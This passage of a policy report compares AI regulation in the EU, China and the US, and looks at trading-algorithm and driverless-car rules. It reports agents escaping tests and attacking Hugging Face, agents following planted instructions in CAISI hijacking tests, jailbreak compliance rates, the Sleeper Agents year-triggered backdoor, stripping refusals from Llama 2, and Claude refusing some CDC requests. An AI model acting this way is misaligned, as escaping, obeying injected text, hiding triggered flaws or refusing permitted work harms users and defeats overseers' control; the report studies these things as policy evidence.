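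So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, companies may decline to answer a "simple" request, but *Article 91* obliges developers of general-purpose models to reply.

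A European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a journalist's question about the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

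On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies have to report them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In November Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step, although news reports in October had already called this an investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced any forced evaluation, restriction, recall or fine.

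The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that involved an unreleased model. In the Commission's favour, the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But OpenAI had meant to run a closed test, so "real-world" describes what went wrong better than what the company planned. The Commission would have a stronger case over models that were already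 on the market when they misbehaved.

### China's filing and its test

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use such systems only internally. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

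The company tests its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the regulator's provincial office an assessment report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Officials can then test the model with their own questions before the file goes to the national office. A company whose app uses a model that somebody else has already filed can usually complete a shorter local registration instead.

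The assessment is based on the standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would probably not get its service filed. The standard sets these minimums, and officials can ask for more.

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
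| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 2,000 questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, damage to the country's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The second is discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. The other three are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy is vital, such as medical advice. The company must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

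A sample of 1,000 questions separates good chatbots from slightly worse ones fairly well. A chatbot that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would pass in about 99% of attempts, while one at 88% would pass in only about 3%. But the 90% pass mark applies to the overall score. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, which is 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a chatbot could get every question about one kind of discrimination wrong and still score 97.5%. Companies also write their own question banks, and if a company trains its chatbot on those questions, the score will be a poor measure of how the chatbot handles new ones. Questions from officials partly guard against this.

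The regulator counted 346 services that had completed filing by the end of March 2025, 238 of them added during 2024. The total has grown since, so 346 is best read as a minimum for late 2026.

### One chatbot in both markets

Suppose a company wants to offer Quill, a chatbot that answers questions and edits photographs, in both markets. Quill runs on the company's own model, the 200-billion-parameter one from the calculation above.

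In Europe, the company notifies the Commission that its model has crossed 10^25 operations, evaluates the model and prepares the paperwork. It makes Quill identify itself as a machine and adds filters against sexual images. It can then launch without waiting for the Commission to respond. If the filters are poor, the AI Office can act against Quill under the ban. The Omnibus made the AI Office the only authority for most chatbots whose provider also developed the model. The office can inspect the company's European offices and impose daily penalties for non-compliance. If the model helps people hack hospitals, the Commission can use its separate powers over models.

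An employer that wants to adapt Quill to rank job applicants faces another obstacle from December 2027. It could become the provider of a high-risk system and need a conformity assessment, which would require technical documents from Quill's maker. The Omnibus requires the maker to help unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn Quill into a high-risk system. By putting that prohibition in its terms, the maker could make this use of Quill very difficult without involving any authority.

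In China, most of the obstacles come before launch. Quill could fail the company's own tests, the provincial office could send the file back after asking its own questions, or the national office could decline to complete the filing. If Quill produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop it, retrain Quill and report the incident. The regulator can also suspend the service.

The two systems can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Quill is likely to fail in China if it talks freely about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but no European authority has grounds to object. If Quill is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, Europe treats that as a systemic risk, while none of the 31 Chinese risks is specifically about hacking ability. The Chinese catch-all for other illegal content might cover some of Quill's answers, but the Chinese test doesn't measure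 how capable the model is.

South Korea would require less of Quill than the EU or China would. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users they are dealing with AI and to label generated content. "High-impact" uses, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, also need risk management and human oversight. Special safety duties begin at 10^26 operations, and Quill's model is well below that threshold. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. No official has to approve a chatbot before launch. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

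### Does Europe regulate use and China speech?

Unlike Europe, China makes political acceptability a condition of entry. Both regulate uses and output, although people often say that Europe regulates what AI is used for and China regulates what it says. Europe's high-risk rules do depend on use, since the same software can be unregulated in a shop and high-risk in a police station. But its rules on systemic risk apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and its ban on sexual images is about output. China's rules also depend on use, because a company can run an unfiled model in its own offices. Most of the 31 risks, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator.

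The obvious objection to the Chinese system is that it is censorship. Its defenders can reply that Chinese law already imposes similar limits on websites and publishers, and that the cap on wrongful refusals stops companies from making their chatbots useless out of caution. But the questions a chatbot must not refuse include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making it silent on politics. The company has to teach it acceptable answers, which gives the state more influence over what users read than a list of forbidden topics would.

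Companies may also complain that officials have too much discretion. The Chinese system is better in this respect than the American review of frontier models, whose criteria are secret, because a company can at least read the Chinese standard and test itself against the numbers in it. But the company can't tell from those numbers whether an official will accept a particular answer, and there is no published deadline after which it can treat the regulator's silence as approval.

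Critics of the European system mostly complain that it checks too little. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers, object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Virkkunen defends the Act in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, saying it gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public. Postponing the high-risk duties by more than a year has not helped that certainty, although enforcing them without technical standards would have left companies guessing what compliance meant.

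The Commission's better answer to the letter is that it now has the power to evaluate models and is building a facility for it. Until it uses that power, Europe depends on developers' test results about as much as the United States does, though a European developer can be fined for giving false results in reply to a formal request.

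## May governments treat models differently by openness, country of origin or political slant?

Governments sometimes favour or exclude AI models because of who can download them, which country they come from or which political views their answers support. A government has wide freedom to do this when choosing software for its own offices, but it needs a much better reason to stop other people from using a model.

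### Open and closed models

The White House framework for reviewing frontier models before release covers only closed models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

The EU AI Act has a narrower exemption for open-source models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must give to the authorities and to companies that build on their models. It must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

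Europe reasons that publishing a model already gives some of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. The Trump administration has not published its framework, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models because start-ups can build on them without depending on another company's service, and because businesses and agencies can use them on sensitive data that they could not send to an outside provider.

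Open models also protect users from being cut off. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could do nothing about it, whereas a company running downloaded weights on its own computers would have kept working. Open models can be cheaper, too. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a seven-month congressional investigation found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were competitive and much cheaper. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba models in customer support.

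The developer of an open model can't cut off its users, but it also can't recall their copies, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Suppose a model turns out to be dangerous two months after release. The developer of a closed model withdraws it, so the harm lasts two months, but the harm from an open model might last for the two years in which it is still worth using, making it twelve times as large. Under the rule for admitting a system without a test (p × H < (1 − p) × B), a closed model whose possible harm is 5 times its benefit is worth releasing if its chance of being unsafe is below about 17%. For the open version, the limit falls to 1.6%, or to about 3% if openness also doubles the benefit. A gatekeeper should therefore want more evidence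 before an open release than before a closed one.

The best defence of the American exemption is that open models trail closed ones, so the government has usually already reviewed an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind on average, and the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, can be longer or shorter than an average over many benchmarks.

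Even a reliable gap would only give defenders a few months to fix the flaws that the closed model found. The open model would still lack the closed one's safeguards. Anyone could remove the refusals from an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and no company would be monitoring the accounts.

A second defence is that many leading open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to give the NSA early access. A review would then delay only American open models, and the congressional investigation found that the United States already lacks open models that match China's on price and performance. This is a good argument against a long compulsory review, but a weaker one against a voluntary review of up to 30 days for American developers, which would at least give the government some warning.

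A compulsory review of open models would also face the strongest free-speech objection, but an invitation to voluntary review would raise little such difficulty. Europe's exemption suits its purpose reasonably well because it removes some paperwork but does not cover models that pose serious risks. The American exemption excuses the models for which a check before release matters most, and it would be easier to defend if it covered only open models well behind the frontier.

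### The DeepSeek order

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew wide attention in early 2025 for its cheap and capable models. The Pentagon began blocking access to DeepSeek that January, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February.

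The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replaced scattered rules for American civilian agencies with a single order, signed on 24 July 2026 but not published until October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors must check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in their work for an agency, and report any use within three business days of finding it (Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

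Agencies can ask for exceptions, and DHS must review the order every year. However, ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had to ask within 60 days after the order was issued. That period ended in September, about a month before the order was published, so a supplier that first read it in October was too late to persuade its customer to apply. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders that give no reasons.

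### Foreign servers and local weights

Most of DHS's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's own service stores users' personal details and prompts on servers in China, where the law gives the state wide access to company records. An official who pasted a draft contract into the app might in effect be handing it to a foreign government. This risk is a sound reason to keep federal employees off DeepSeek's app and website.

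It doesn't apply to an American company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its machines in a Virginia data centre, because nothing goes to China unless somebody connects the model to a server there. Yet the order requires agencies to remove that company's product as well.

DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence DHS cited was research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Flaws in the app are very weak evidence of flaws in the model weights, which can run without it.

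Better evidence comes from CAISI, the government's model-testing body, which published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to local use. In one test, it planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while it worked. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American frontier models in the comparison. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

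An agency could reasonably refuse to use a model with those hijacking results for any job that involves reading outsiders' emails. But the results are for particular models, all now more than a year old. The order would still apply if DeepSeek fixed the problem, and it would not cover an equally weak model from Canada. The models' tendency to repeat official narratives more often is easier to connect with origin, because Chinese rules require public chatbots to give acceptable answers on politics. Even so, another company can retrain the weights. In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

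The risk of hidden behaviour is the best argument for a rule based on country of origin. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that developers can train a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert flaws when it gives 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An agency could test such a model thoroughly without ever using the phrase that triggers the flaws. Any developer could hide behaviour this way, but a hostile government has an unusually strong motive to do so and can pressure companies in its territory.

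This justifies excluding Chinese weights from weapons, intelligence work and other systems where a single failure at a critical moment could be disastrous. There is hardly any justification for keeping them out of a program that summarises public comments on a fishing rule, especially if the program has no internet access and a person reads the summaries. Most agencies' needs fall between these two cases, and an exception process could handle them if it stayed open and DHS granted exceptions generously.

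### From government devices to critical infrastructure

Congress has considered broader bans. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2025, would have kept AI from all "foreign adversaries" out of federal agencies. According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, the bill included a public register of such systems and a way for developers to have their systems removed from it. The China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. It was still in a House committee in November.

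The second part of that bill could apply to well-known American products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. After enough retraining, it is hard to say whether a model is still Chinese. The bill's sponsors would need to define what counts as Chinese before suppliers could certify their models.

Supporters also make an argument about values. At a hearing on the 2025 bill, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism" (AP, *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025). CAISI's findings on political questions give his claim some support, but "inescapably" goes too far because retraining can change how a model answers such questions. Anthropic also competes with the companies the bill would exclude.

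On 20 November, the House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended removing them from government systems, government contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Private electricity companies would then face a restriction that now applies only to agencies. Attacks on power grids are a good reason for strict security rules, but those rules could require any model to pass a hijacking test and run without outside connections. If officials believe such tests miss hidden triggers, they should explain why the danger in a given function is great enough to exclude every Chinese model from it.

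The report also accuses some Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. That might justify penalizing the developers who did it, but it doesn't show that other Chinese developers' models endanger an electricity company.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat each other's goods and services equally, and must not treat foreign goods worse than similar domestic ones. They must treat foreign service suppliers no worse than domestic ones only in sectors they have agreed to open. The rules for both goods and services largely exempt what a government buys for its own use. A separate agreement restricts discrimination in government procurement, but China has not joined it. The DeepSeek order is therefore unlikely to breach trade law.

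A ban on selling Chinese AI services to the public would be harder to defend. China could argue that a Chinese chatbot and an American one are "like" services and that the ban favours the American one. A ban on downloading free weights would raise a further difficulty because it is unclear whether a free download counts as trade.

The United States would probably invoke the security exception, which lets a WTO member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances including war or another emergency in international relations. American governments have long maintained that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over goods crossing Russian territory. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible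 connection with it. Russia won under that test, but in 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of the exception to justify tariffs on steel and aluminium.

A ban on Chinese models in power stations might pass that test, but a ban on Chinese AI homework tutors would be less likely to. Trade law is a weak restraint in practice because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal effect.

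American courts may give a foreign company more protection, though mostly on procedure. In a 2026 case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, the federal appeals court in Washington found that the Defense Department had made procedural errors in designating the company. The court sent the designation back to the department without cancelling it.

### Executive Order 14319 and "woke AI"

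President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

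The order's stated ground is accuracy. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. An agency has good reason to avoid such a model, whatever the politics behind it. But the only dogma the order names is associated with the left. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the objectionable concepts, although social scientists study both and disagree about the evidence. A model could satisfy the first principle by describing that research fairly, and an official could still complain that it broke the second.

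The budget office's December 2025 guidance partly avoids this problem by relying on disclosure. At a minimum, agencies must get a vendor's rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model and how to use it, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, including the vendor's standing instructions to the model and the results of bias tests, but the guidance sets no passing score.

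A vendor that wants to show that its model is neutral could test it with paired prompts, such as requests for essays for and against stricter gun laws. Testers then compare how often the model refuses each side, how many caveats it adds and how good the essays are. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs. It used AI models, mainly its own, to grade the answers, so an outsider would want to repeat the grading with human judges of different political views.

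A small gap in such a test is weak evidence of slant unless the sample is large. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 300 requests from one side (4%) and 18 of 300 from the other (6%). If the refusals are independent, the margin of error on that two-point difference is about 3.5 points, so the model may have no slant. With 3,000 pairs, the same percentages would give a margin of about 1.1 points and would be good evidence of slant.

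A model can respond the same way to matched prompts from opposing political sides and still not be neutral. Someone has to choose the prompts, and the correct answer to some questions suits one party better. A model that gave equal support to the claims that vaccines do and don't cause autism would treat both sides the same but be wrong. Agencies would do better to test for accuracy on factual questions and equal treatment on questions of value, and to publish the prompts. People would still disagree about which group some questions belong in, but vendors could see what officials were asking for.

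The order is probably lawful in most of its uses as a purchasing rule, because the government can decide what its own tools should produce. But it can't use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from being dismissed for their opinions in many circumstances, and in 2013 that Congress could not make groups adopt an official view as a condition of funding. Requiring that the version of a model sold to agencies avoid certain slants is therefore much easier to defend than requiring the developer to retrain the version it sells to everyone.

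The Federal Trade Commission may soon cross that line. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, reports that the agency intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice. If a company advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to favour one party, customers have some reason to feel deceived. If the company made no such promise, penalising it for slant would be much closer to censorship.

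### Anthropic's two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the department asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

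On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the designation on 3 March.

The department argues that it can't depend on a supplier that may disagree with its missions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Officials added that a model is a "black box", so a hostile supplier could hide something in an update. They also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for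 Disease Control and Prevention.

Anthropic replied that officials were punishing it for its public views. It said that the restrictions were contract terms, that it could not see or alter a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before use. It added that the disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

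### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk of "an adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concludes that the law is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memo behind the designation, had emailed the company the day after Hegseth signed it to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

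The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which DHS later used against DeepSeek. Its definition is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the test is what the company does, not why. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk,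 according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the difference in wording largely explains how both rulings could stand. It doesn't settle whether the majority read the 2018 law sensibly. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that and a contract dispute are enough to show a risk of manipulation, the department could designate almost any developer after a disagreement. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic similarly warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

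Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition. They argued that the department announced its decision first and found reasons later, and that developers will avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The effect on safeguards is a prediction, but Hegseth did announce the designation on 27 February, before the 2 March date on Michael's memo.

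The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by late November. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling, which the government was expected to appeal, blocks Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic and stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

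### Buying for itself and choosing for others

Nobody in the Anthropic case disputed that the department could buy its AI from someone else. Lin said so in her ruling, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The parties disputed how far the department could extend its refusal beyond its own purchases. The table groups the main American measures by whose choices they restrict.

| Measure | Who loses the choice | Status in late 2026 |
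|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Agencies buying language models | In force |
| DeepSeek order | Civilian agencies, and contractors in their work for them | In force |
| Anthropic's designation under the 2018 law | The Defense Department, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |
| House committees' recommendation on Chinese models | Operators of critical infrastructure, in sensitive functions | Proposed |
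| Hegseth's February ban | Any company that does business with the military, even in unrelated work | Blocked |
| Export-control letter on Fable 5 | Foreign users, and in practice everyone | Withdrawn |

In the first three rows the government acts mainly as a customer. It can choose between suppliers for reasons that would be poor grounds for a law, such as price, convenience or a bad working relationship. This partly applies to contractors too, because an agency has an interest in the tools they use on its work, though not in those they use for unrelated work. Government lawyers eventually accepted much of this. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, and later conceded that no statute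 supported Hegseth's wider ban.

The government can exclude products from the whole market for security reasons if Congress authorizes it. The Federal Communications Commission already keeps some Chinese telecommunications equipment and drones out of the United States through its "Covered List". The chair and senior Democrat of the House committee that oversees the commission think this process lacks transparency and consistency. Financial Express' *New bill proposed to overhaul Chinese tech bans* (2026) reports that their bill would require the commission to consult the Commerce Department before some decisions and give Congress a week's notice before adding to the list. A similar list for AI models would need at least those safeguards, and developers should be able to see the evidence and respond to it.

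A very large customer can do a company as much damage as a regulator can. Losing its agreement with the department would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that reinstating all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not dispute this. Most of that loss would come from other customers, who had no complaint about Claude but would leave to protect their own contracts.

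## What do stock exchanges and public roads require of automated participants?

Whoever runs an exchange or a road system has to set terms that strangers can meet, whereas a buyer can turn down an AI system for almost any reason. Exchanges have accepted orders from computers for decades, and driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

### Who answers for a trading algorithm

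American investors reach a stock exchange through a broker-dealer, a firm licensed to trade securities for its customers or itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010, makes the broker responsible for the risks of every order sent under its identifier, whether a person or a program wrote it. The broker's system must reject orders that would put the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The broker can't delegate these financial controls to a customer, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

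The American rule limits an algorithm's output and has little to do with how the algorithm makes decisions. The European Union also regulates how firms test and introduce algorithms, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), which traders call RTS 6. It implements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets.

A firm must test a trading algorithm away from its live systems and check that it communicates properly with the exchange. A designated person then authorises its use, with limits on how many securities it can trade, how large its orders can be and how many exchanges it can use. Once the algorithm is running, the firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. If a strategy repeats itself a set number of times, it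 must switch off until a member of staff restarts it.

Some brokers let clients send orders directly to an exchange. Under RTS 6, the broker must first review the client's ownership, strategies and controls, and then check the client's orders against limits that only the broker can change.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on unintended trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update to Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched this function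 on.

The old function no longer detected when it had filled an order, because Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and not retested the function, so the eighth server kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this started the old function on those too.

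A second technician could have spotted the missed server. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Either check would have caught this fault. The lack of a limit at the point where orders left the router mattered more, because such a limit would have worked whatever the fault was. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost immediately.

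The SEC's rule already required automatic limits of this kind. Knight reviewed its controls in 2011 and decided that they complied. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error. A gatekeeper that relies on a firm's own assurance should at least require the firm to show that its cut-off works.

A cut-off also has to be hard to override. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators found that the trader had been able to dismiss the warnings without reading them all. The sales set off a brief crash in Nordic markets, after which the EU's markets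 regulator, ESMA, examined how firms apply their limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, says firms must have "hard blocks" that a trader can't lift alone, and recommends warnings only as an addition to them.

### California's three permits

California requires driverless-car companies to qualify for access to public roads in stages. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April. The table lists the requirements for cars and the number of permit holders that the California DMV (2026) listed in October and November. Some of these permit holders qualified under earlier rules.

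| Permit | Testing on public roads needed first | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | 26 |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 6 |
| Commercial deployment | Normally a further 50,000 miles without a driver | 4 |

Heavy trucks need ten times the test mileage of lighter vehicles in California. Companies must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. Permits limit where and when a car can drive. Nuro, for example, can deploy its vehicles in two counties south of San Francisco at up to 35 miles an hour, in fair weather, light rain or moderate fog. Companies that carry passengers in robotaxis must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements don't change under the new rules, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

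Even a well-known company has to log test miles. Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, CBT News reports, and in late 2026 it still held only the first permit.

The required mileage is weak evidence of safety, however. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Under the 3/n rule for clean trials, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only a rate worse than about one in 17,000 miles, which is 30 times the human rate. Showing with the same confidence that a car matches the human rate would take about 1.5 million clean miles. During the first stage, a safety driver also prevents some of the car's crashes. The minimum mileage can screen out companies whose cars plainly don't work, but the decision to let the others carry passengers has to rest on the safety case and much longer records.

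### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

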